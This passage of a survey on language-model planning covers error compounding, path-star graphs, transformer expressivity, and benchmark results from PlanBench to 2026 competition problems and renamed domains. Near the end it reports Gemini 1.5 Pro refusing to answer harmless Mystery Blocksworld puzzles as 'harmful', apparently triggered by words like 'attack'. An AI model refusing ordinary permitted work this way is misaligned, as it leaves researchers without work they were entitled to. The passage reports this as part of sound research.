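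Kambhampati and colleagues based their case on GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and 2024. They still saw a use for language models in planning, and proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which a model suggests plans and outside programs check them.

### Small errors over long plans

If each step of a plan is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole plan of *n* steps is correct with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.37. LeCun (2024) made the same argument about tokens in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

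The table shows the formula's result for the six-action plan for the four-block problem, the longest of the shortest plans in PlanBench's Blocksworld set, a 100-action plan, and LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan in Corrêa and colleagues' study.

| Accuracy per action | 6 actions | 16 actions | 100 actions | 1,194 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.000006 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
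| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the length at which the chance of success falls to one half as ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which is about 69 steps for a per-step accuracy of 0.99 and about 693 for 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point, barely visible on short problems, therefore allows plans ten times as long with the same chance of success.

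Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Whether an error can be repaired depends partly on the domain. In Blocksworld, another action can undo any legal action, so a needless move only makes the plan longer. But in Sokoban, a legal push can trap a box permanently. In either domain, an illegal action in the final plan makes the plan invalid.

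Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The prompts told the models what to look up and add, so they did not have to plan. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including the larger models.

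Reasoning models did not show this effect. Without intermediate reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps of the task in a single answer, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. The task was to keep a running total, which is much simpler than tracking a planning state. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when it is given the plan, so an invalid plan does not by itself prove that the model chose its actions badly.

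A model that reasons before answering can also repair its errors. Miranda proposes a two-state model as an alternative to the exponential formula. At each step, a correct reasoning trace goes wrong with probability *e*, and one that has gone wrong returns to a correct line with probability *r*. After many steps, the probability of being on a correct line settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, it is about 0.91, whether the trace has 100 steps or 10,000. The exponential formula assumes that errors are independent, so it fails when the model can detect an earlier mistake and correct it. VAL checks only the final plan, so mistakes in the trace do no harm if the model corrects them before writing the plan. The model still has to write out the final plan without error, but copying a finished plan is easier than devising one.

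*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a weaker argument against compounding, which is that sampling several answers and choosing the most common one helps, and would not if errors built up uniformly. But this method can help even when errors compound exactly as the formula predicts. For example, if 37 of 100 answers are right and the 63 wrong ones are all different, the right answer is still the most common.

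### Training that hides the need to look ahead

The compounding argument assumes that the model usually predicts the next token correctly. If it does, a program that spots errors and backtracks could still extract a good plan. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) question whether training produces such a model, and they built a very simple task to show that it may not.

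A path-star graph has a central node from which several separate arms lead outwards. The model receives the connections in random order, together with the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. With two arms, a problem might look like this:

```
Connections: 5→2, 7→3, 9→1, 7→5, 3→9, 2→8
Start: 7   Goal: 8
Answer: 7 5 2 8
```

Only the step from 7 to 5 requires a choice, because every later node has a single outgoing connection. Someone solving the puzzle can start at the goal, follow the connections back from 8 to 2 to 5, and reverse the result.

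Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. At each position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones, and predicts the next. When the model learns to predict the 2 in this answer, it already has "7 5" in front of it and only needs to find the connection that starts at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut lets the model predict every node except the first one after the centre.

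The model could therefore learn to trace the path back from the goal only from the first choice in the answer. This is hard because the model has to combine several lookups to make that choice, and if any of them is wrong, its answer is no better than a guess, so training does not reward getting part of the method right. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations to try. Under certain assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from the first choice alone takes time exponential in the length of the path.

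Researchers trained small transformers, the pretrained model GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different design, on 200,000 graphs per experiment. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about once in *d* attempts, where *d* is the number of arms, the same rate as random guessing. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

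Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When models learned to write the path backwards from the goal, where no step requires a choice, even those trained from scratch solved the task. The second change replaced the correct earlier tokens with dummy symbols, which made the shortcut impossible. On most graphs the models then could not fit even the training data, but on some of the easier ones they learned to solve new examples.

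Others have looked for a more reliable remedy by having the model predict more than the next token:

- Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several coming tokens at once. On graphs with two arms, predicting just one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. In a simplified transformer they showed why: the model learned to attend to the goal and then trace the path backwards.
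- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on a graph with five arms, where multi-token prediction failed. Its models learned to rank coming tokens by how soon they appear.
- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% on every path-star graph tested, with models that also learned to predict their own next internal state.

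Ordinary next-token training can work too. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the task learnable with small changes, such as masking some of the earlier answer tokens, mixing arms of different lengths, or sometimes naming a node in the middle of the arm as the target. All of these let the model practise part of the backward search before it has to do all of it. Several worked even though the shortcut was still available, so removing it is not essential. Huang and colleagues similarly found that next-token training began to work on branching trees, where the shortcut is useless, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. Frydenlund's methods all struggled as the graphs grew, though his largest had only five arms of up to 15 nodes. He argues that the original task is too fragile to support conclusions about planning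 in general.

The failure also depends on where the graph is stored. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained a model to memorise the connections of one very large path-star graph instead of supplying a new graph in each prompt. The model then found paths it had never seen in full. Its internal representations of the nodes had come to reflect distances in the graph, so finding a path was closer to moving in the right direction on a map than to following a long chain of lookups. A PDDL problem, however, presents new facts in each prompt, so it resembles the version on which next-token training fails.

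Planning problems often have the same structure as a path-star graph, in that a late requirement determines an early choice. For example, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) treats the table as the centre of such a graph and each tower of blocks as an arm. In the four-block problem, b1 should go onto the table rather than onto b3, because b4 has to go onto b3 later. A model that writes its plan immediately has to account for this before it writes the later steps.

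A reasoning model can work in the easier order, backward from the goal. Before writing the first action, it can note that the goal puts b4 on b3, that b4 must first be clear, and that b1 must therefore come off and stay clear of b3. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that their result does not contradict earlier proofs that models can learn many-step tasks when the training text spells out the steps. Their path-star experiments tested a model that has to answer at once. The experiments do not show whether a model trained on ordinary text learns to write such a backward analysis without being shown one.

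### How much a transformer can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the token's representation with information from earlier tokens. A longer prompt increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers, so the model can perform only a fixed number of successive operations before it produces its next token, however hard the problem is. Kambhampati and colleagues use this to argue that a system with constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, and LeCun makes the same point.

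Complexity theory describes this limit with the class TC⁰, the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate tests whether more than half its inputs are 1. Such circuits can perform many operations in parallel but few in sequence. Intermediate tokens lift this restriction because the model can read each token it has written and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the number of layers limits how many successive operations a model can perform when it answers at once, whereas *T* intermediate tokens allow about *T* successive operations.

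The table gives the main results for an input of length *n*. Most of the results that allow intermediate tokens come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these and later theorems, whose exact assumptions differ slightly.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
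|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² steps |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The results assume that numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The limits in the first two rows also matter only if some problems in P lie outside TC⁰. Most theorists believe that some do, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved it.

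In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) build a broader claim on this theory. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it in a number of layers that grows only as a power of log *n*. They hypothesize that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more successive steps of computation and not just more parallel computation. They prove that in some specially constructed decision problems, even choosing approximately optimal actions is inherently serial. A larger model with the same number of layers would not overcome this, but a longer reasoning trace could. The hypothesis concerns the worst case, and Liu and colleagues accept that parallel methods may solve most instances that occur in practice.

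STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete in general. A transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve only problems in P, so it cannot solve every STRIPS problem if P and PSPACE differ, as theorists generally assume. The same limit applies to any classical planner that runs in polynomial time, so it gives no reason to expect language models to do worse than planners. However, a program can erase and reuse its memory, whereas a reasoning trace only grows, so a long search also takes up a great deal of text.

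Blocksworld is at the other extreme, and the limit on successive steps explains less here than it might seem. Tracking the state through a long plan doesn't have to be done one action at a time. In STRIPS, a fact holds before a given action if the most recent action to change it made it true, or if it held at the start and no action has changed it since. In the four-block plan, the hand is empty before "unstack b4 b2" because the last action to affect it was "put-down b1". A constant-depth circuit can therefore check all the preconditions of a plan at the same time. The recipe of putting every block on the table is just as easy to follow, since each next action depends on only a few such facts. In principle, then, a transformer could write a valid Blocksworld plan of any length without a reasoning trace.

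Shorter plans are harder to find. To free one particular block without dismantling every tower, the model has to find which blocks stand above it by following a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. Frydenlund notes a proof that a model can follow such a chain with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Finding the shortest plan is harder still when deadlocks overlap.

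These theorems show what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, not what training will produce. For example, a small transformer has enough layers to solve the path-star task, but ordinary training does not find the solution. Likewise, a proof that polynomially long traces suffice for every problem in P does not show that any actual model uses its trace that way. When a model fails on a Blocksworld problem, the cause is more likely to be what it has learned than a limit of its architecture.

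### Four sources of a correct plan

The arguments concern different processes, any of which might produce a valid plan.

| Source | What the model does | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled plan | Reproduces a plan from its training text, perhaps with new names | New problems that resemble no stored plan |
| Learned domain-specific procedure | Applies a recipe that works throughout one domain | Other domains, unrecognised renamed domains, and tasks that require shortest plans |
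| Step-by-step simulation | Works out the facts after each action and checks the next action against them | Choosing between legal actions, about which simulation alone gives no guidance |
| General search | Uses the stated rules to compare alternatives and returns to earlier choices when one fails | Problems with more alternatives than it has tokens to explore |

A system could produce the six-action plan for the four-block problem by recalling it, following a fixed procedure, or searching. Wasted moves suggest that it followed a procedure, though a hasty search can also produce them. Success in an unfamiliar domain with meaningless names and irreversible actions would be better evidence of search.

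A model can also combine these sources. A reasoning model might recall the usual procedure for Blocksworld, simulate each step to check that it is legal, and search only where two blocks are in each other's way. Approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati and colleagues use the term, would then describe where the procedure came from, but not how the model arrived at the plan.

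## How many planning problems can language models solve?

Scores have risen so fast that a score means little without its date, model and problem set. In June 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 solved fewer than 1% of small Blocksworld problems. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition-size problems, more than any classical planner in the same test. Both tests used direct plan generation, in which the model writes the whole plan without tools or feedback, and the problems kept their ordinary names.

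### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the models of 2024

*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the first version of PlanBench, showed the base version of GPT-3 one solved Blocksworld problem and asked for a plan for another. The model found a valid plan for 3 of 500 problems and an optimal plan for 1 of 500. When an unexpected event interrupted a plan, it never found a way to continue. It did well only when it could copy the plan it had been shown, giving a valid plan for 387 of 500 problems that differed from the solved example only in the order of their goal facts.

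One of the printed answers shows how GPT-3 went wrong. Seven blocks lie on the table, and the goal is a single tower with green at the bottom, followed by cyan, silver, blue, red, black and violet. The first step has to be stacking cyan on green. GPT-3's answer included all six correct stackings, but in the order in which the prompt listed the goal facts. It stacked red on blue and then tried to pick up blue, which was impossible because red was on top of it.

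In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested newer models on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems. The usual prompt included one solved example. They also tried a prompt whose example listed, for each action, the facts before it, why it was possible and the facts after it, and they asked GPT-4 to annotate its own plan in the same way. GPT-4 solved 206 problems with the usual prompt and only 214 with the annotated one.

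Many of GPT-4's plans had a more basic flaw than the impossible order in GPT-3's tower. When the researchers ignored all preconditions and delete effects, about 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed. Under these rules, a plan fails only if some goal fact is neither true at the start nor made true by any action in the plan.

For comparison, the researchers gave each of 50 people one of the 600 problems. Of the 50 people, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although the participants weren't asked for the shortest plan. The sample is small, but GPT-4 did clearly worse, at 34%.

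Newer models narrowed the gap in 2024. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested several of them, including OpenAI's first two large reasoning models (LRMs), o1-preview and o1-mini, on the same 600 problems. The table combines these results with those from 2023.

| Model | Year of test | Solved with one example | Solved with no example |
|---|---|---|---|
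| GPT-3 | 2023 | 6 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 37 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 206 | 210 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 170 | 213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 346 | 329 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 289 | 356 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 284 | 376 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | not tested | 340 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | not tested | 587 |

The best model without a reasoning trace, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 63%, still below the human participants. Then o1-preview solved 98%.

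### What o1 could and could not do

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati published their first results on it within about a week. They had long argued that language models only retrieve text approximately, but they described o1 as a different kind of system, apparently trained to reason approximately. OpenAI kept the reasoning traces hidden, so the researchers could only guess how o1 worked.

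Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, extended the tests to other domains and larger problems ("Strawberry" was another name for o1). In Logistics, o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems, where GPT-4 had solved 14% at best. It did much worse on harder sets:

- On 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 actions, o1-preview solved 26. Most of these needed fewer than 28 actions. The smaller o1-mini solved one.
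- On 55 small Sokoban problems, with one to four boxes on grids of at most ten by ten squares, o1-preview solved seven and o1-mini six. Llama 3.1 405B solved none.

Part of the drop in Blocksworld may have been due to how OpenAI ran the model. In the first study, the number of reasoning tokens levelled off when problems needed longer plans, and the researchers suspected that the early version had a cap. Such a cap would make a model do badly on long problems whatever its ability.

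The researchers also took 100 solvable Blocksworld problems and made them unsolvable by adding one requirement to each goal. For example, the goal of the four-block problem has b4 on b3, so they could have added that b4 must also be on b1. Of the 100 problems, o1-preview recognised 27 as unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full plan that could not work for the other 54. Recognising 27 was an improvement on earlier models, which had almost never called a problem unsolvable. In Blocksworld, o1-preview never called a solvable problem unsolvable.

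o1-preview scored higher but cost more to run, at $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.65 for GPT-4o. OpenAI charged for hidden reasoning tokens at the same rate as visible output, and users could not control how many the model produced. The researchers had spent $1,897.55 on the o1 models within a week of their release and over $4,000 by the time of the second paper. Fast Downward, the classical planner, solved all 600 of the original problems on a personal computer in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds per problem.

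### Puzzles that grow until the models fail

The results on larger Blocksworld problems raised the question of whether a reasoning trace only increases the problem size at which models fail. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, investigated this with four puzzles that can be made gradually larger: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. The paper did not use PDDL, but each puzzle has a known starting position, fixed rules and a goal, and a simulator checked every move. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

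The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek R1 with V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The results on medium-sized puzzles are good evidence that reasoning training helps, because the models in each pair are otherwise so similar.

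Two further observations made the researchers doubt that reasoning models acquire a general ability to solve planning problems. The reasoning traces became shorter as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, even though the models had many tokens left to use. Giving a model an explicit algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt also did not help.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experimental design. One objection is decisive for River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river without anyone being left with the wrong companion. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the zero scores on those versions cannot be used to judge the models.

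The objection about output limits is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution fits within the limit for up to 12 disks, which take 4,095 moves and about 41,000 tokens. But most of the models failed before nine disks, where the solution takes only about 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their lists short even when they have room, citing a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from becoming too long. This may explain some failures. However, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the original failures beyond about eight disks as broken rules, repeated states and invalid sequences, which would not appear in a list that only stopped early.

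Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The recursive solution to Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the result shows that the models knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether a model could carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake, a separate ability that writing a long PDDL plan also requires.

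Lawsen notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid solution. Since finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, a model that followed the instructions attempted a harder task than the simulator required. The Blocks World scores may therefore understate what the models could do, but the Tower of Hanoi failures remain valid for the models of early 2025.

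### Competition problems and the models of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reported a more demanding test, which compared the reasoning models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with the planner LAMA. A 2026 revision, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer and older language models and two stronger planners, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which both competed in the 2023 planning competition.

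The 360 new problems belong to the eight domains of that competition's learning track, which was for planners that can train on a domain before the test. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory.

| System | Type | Solved, of 360 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning model | 245 | 68% |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 65% |
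| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 205 | 57% |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | Model without a reasoning trace | 20 | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Model without a reasoning trace | 0 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu. A different random set of problems, or a second attempt at the same ones, might reverse that lead. The result supports the claim in the title that the best language models rival the planners, but it doesn't show that they have overtaken them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in the study, so its score of 245 doesn't show how many problems later models could solve.

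The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI released them four months apart in 2025, but only GPT-5 writes a reasoning trace. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model first released before either of them, in January 2025, solved 157 problems. Reasoning training therefore seems to matter much more than release date, although these models also differ in other ways.

The results differ greatly between domains, which the totals don't show. The next table shows the results from the first version of the study, out of 45 problems per domain.

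| Domain | Task | Largest problem | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 477 blocks | 28 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 18 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 899 tiles | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by lift | 470 passengers | 45 | 27 | 23 | 35 |
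| Rovers | Collect samples, take images and send data | 29 rovers | 34 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their goal squares | 78 boxes | 21 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 474 spanners | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages over a road network | 49 vehicles | 33 | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | | | 204 | 157 | 155 | 205 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA's total only because of two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 83 problems and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122. In the revised study, the language models again lead in Childsnack and Spanner but trail in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban.

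LAMA's weakness in Spanner probably comes from its heuristics. A worker walks along a one-way corridor to a gate, picking up spanners, and each spanner breaks after tightening one nut. LAMA estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring delete effects, so its estimates treat a single spanner as if it never breaks and can tighten every nut. Picking up a second spanner therefore does not reduce the estimated distance. The search tends to send the worker ahead with too few spanners, and the worker can't go back. A person who reads the rules will see that the worker should pick up every spanner along the way. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems, while the longest plan LAMA found had 21 actions.

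Childsnack has a similar trap. Making a sandwich uses up its ingredients, so a planner can waste gluten-free bread on a child who could have eaten any kind. In the relaxed problem, the bread never runs out. In both domains, a planner can avoid the trap by following a simple rule, and a language model that finds or remembers this rule does not need to search. Coverage in these domains therefore measures something different from coverage in Sokoban, where no such rule is known. GPT-5 solved a third of the Sokoban problems, still well above o1-preview's share a year earlier on a different set with at most four boxes.

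The models show the opposite weakness in Miconic. Its problems need no search if plan length does not matter, because the lift can fetch and deliver one passenger at a time. With 470 passengers, that takes up to 1,880 actions. LAMA solved all 45 problems, but GPT-5 failed on ten and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 22. They more likely failed because the plans were long, or because they lost track of where passengers were, than because they could not find a strategy.

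### How long the valid plans are

Reasoning models have nevertheless improved most visibly on long plans. GPT-4 had failed on most problems that required 16 actions or fewer. Corrêa and colleagues report that the language models they tested wrote several valid plans of more than 500 actions, each in one attempt. If errors were independent and could not be repaired, a model would have to get about 99.86% of its actions right to have a 50% chance of completing a 500-action plan.

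A plan of 500 actions is about as long as the solution to Tower of Hanoi with nine disks, a size at which most of the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had already failed. The comparison is loose, since an action in Miconic may be easier to get right than a move in Tower of Hanoi. But these plans show that the point of failure found in early 2025 was not a fixed limit on reasoning models.

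Language models still fail when problems become large enough. GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the 45 Blocksworld problems, even though putting every block on the table and then rebuilding the towers works at any size. But failure on the largest problems does not by itself show that a system cannot plan, since LAMA solved only 28 of the 45 within its time and memory limits. LAMA fails because it reaches those limits before it finds a plan, whereas a language model can fail before reaching any limit if it writes an illegal action.

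### Cost and guarantees

Prices have fallen since o1-preview. The first version of the study by Corrêa and colleagues cost about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for DeepSeek R1, including a second set of prompts with renamed problems. There were 720 prompts in total, so GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per problem, a third of what o1-preview had cost for problems of at most five blocks. GPT-5 always answered within 30 minutes, the planners' time limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten.

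The price of a prompt does not reflect most of the difference in hardware between language models and planners. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that running it takes more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, over a hundred times the memory they allowed each planner. The hardware that runs GPT-5 and Gemini is not public. Anyone who already has a problem in PDDL would normally try a classical planner first and use a language model only if the planner failed, as LAMA did on two thirds of the Spanner problems.

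A classical planner also offers guarantees that a language model does not. The first is soundness, which means that every plan it returns is valid, because it builds the plan from actions it has checked. A language model may return an invalid plan that looks as plausible as a valid one, so without a validator, a user could not tell which 205 of GPT-5's answers were correct. Running VAL on every answer lets the user discard the invalid plans.

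The second guarantee is completeness, which a validator cannot supply. Given enough time and memory, a complete planner will find a plan whenever one exists. It can also prove that a problem has no solution by exhausting all the reachable states, although this is practical only for fairly small problems. When a language model fails to find a plan, asking again may or may not help, and the failure does not show that the problem is unsolvable. A model may also fail to recognize an unsolvable problem, as o1-preview did when it wrote full plans for more than half of the impossible Blocksworld goals.

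### Adding constraints

In most of these domains, a model can succeed with a recipe that ignores everything except the goal. Constraints on how the goal is reached can make such a recipe useless. Suppose the four-block problem has the added rule that b1 must never be on the table. This rules out the usual plan, which begins by putting b1 there. The shortest plan now has six moves: b1 onto b3, b4 onto the table, b1 onto b2, b4 onto b3, b1 onto b4, and b2 onto b1. These moves take 12 actions instead of the usual six, and b1 moves three times.

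*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that uses PDDL 3.0, a version of the language that can express conditions on the whole course of a plan. Some constraints require a fact to hold in every state, and others require it to hold at least once. A third kind requires that if one fact is true at some point, another is true then or later.

A program finds a shortest plan for the ordinary problem, then adds constraints that make this plan unusable but leave the problem solvable. A classical planner computes the length of the new shortest plan, and templates translate the problem into English. In one example, an agent moves through rooms to reach a red ball. This takes four actions without constraints, but 14 when a green door must stay locked, the agent must visit a certain room, and a purple box must afterwards be in another room.

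The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in five environments: Blocksworld, Logistics, Sokoban, and two in which an agent moves through rooms or does household tasks. Each environment had 30 problems for each number of constraints. The prompts asked for a shortest plan. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 found one for the following share of problems:

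| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plan found by o3 | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

The models without reasoning traces typically failed on problems with more than one constraint. With ten constraints, most of the models could not find a valid plan of any length for most problems.

The invalid plans for the red-ball problem contain three kinds of mistake. In o3's plan, the agent picks up the purple box without first facing it. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plan, the agent tries to put the box down while facing a door, where there is no free space. DeepSeek R1's plan does not meet the requirement about where the box must end up. The first two plans break ordinary preconditions, so the added constraints did not directly cause those errors, but they did make the plans longer and give the models more to keep track of.

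The benchmark cannot fully separate the effect of constraints from that of plan length, because each added constraint tends to lengthen the shortest plan. Mantenoglou and colleagues also found that models wrote more reasoning tokens when the shortest plan was longer. Shojaee and colleagues had seen reasoning traces shrink near the point of failure, but their tests included puzzles with far longer solutions. Even so, o3's Blocksworld scores drop steeply on problems that a classical planner can still solve optimally. On average, the benchmark's programs generated, solved and checked a new constrained problem in about a tenth of the time that a language model needed to answer it.

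## Do models still plan when the names lose their meaning?

The scores in the previous section come from problems with familiar names, so they don't show how much the models relied on the rules in the prompt. Renamed domains test this. GPT-4 solved almost none of the renamed problems in 2023. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many competition-size problems with random names as with ordinary ones.

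### What a drop in the score can show

Every valid plan stays valid after renaming, so a solver that used only the logic of a problem would score the same on both versions, apart from chance. If a model solves *s* problems with ordinary names and *r* of the same problems with new names, the number it solves falls by a fraction (*s* − *r*)/*s*.

The drop could mean that the model had been recalling plans it associates with the familiar words, as the retrieval account of Kambhampati and colleagues predicts, but new names can also make a problem harder to process. A random string such as "x7qk2f" usually takes up several tokens, where "stack" takes one, so the prompt, the reasoning trace and the plan all get longer. The model also has to keep track of what each string stands for and copy it exactly. A 500-action plan with three names per action contains 1,500 names. If the model miscopies one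 name in 10,000, its chance of copying them all correctly is 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 86%. About one in seven otherwise valid plans would then fail because of copying errors, which have little to do with planning.

Misleading names cause different problems from meaningless ones. *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* (2026) distinguishes random strings, which remove the cues in the names, from the vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld, which supplies wrong cues. In an extreme case from 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues could not test Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld because the model refused to answer, on the grounds that a response would be harmful. The many uses of words like "attack" and "pain" in the prompts probably triggered the refusal.

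A high score on renamed problems can also mislead, since a model may recognise the original domain despite the new names. The names used in Mystery Blocksworld have been public for years, so a newer model may have seen in training that "feast" stands for unstacking.

### GPT-4, o1 and Mystery Blocksworld

The table shows how many of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems several models solved in 2023 and 2024 under each set of names. A dash marks a combination without a published score.

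| Model | Solved examples in prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 346 | 19 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 376 | 5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 284 | 21 | – |
| o1-mini | 0 | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 0 | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Without an example solution, GPT-4 solved 210 problems with ordinary names, one with misleading words and none with random strings. The English prompts for the ordinary and misleading versions also state the rules differently, but this doesn't account for the drop. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 both versions in PDDL, it solved 106 problems with ordinary names and three with misleading ones.

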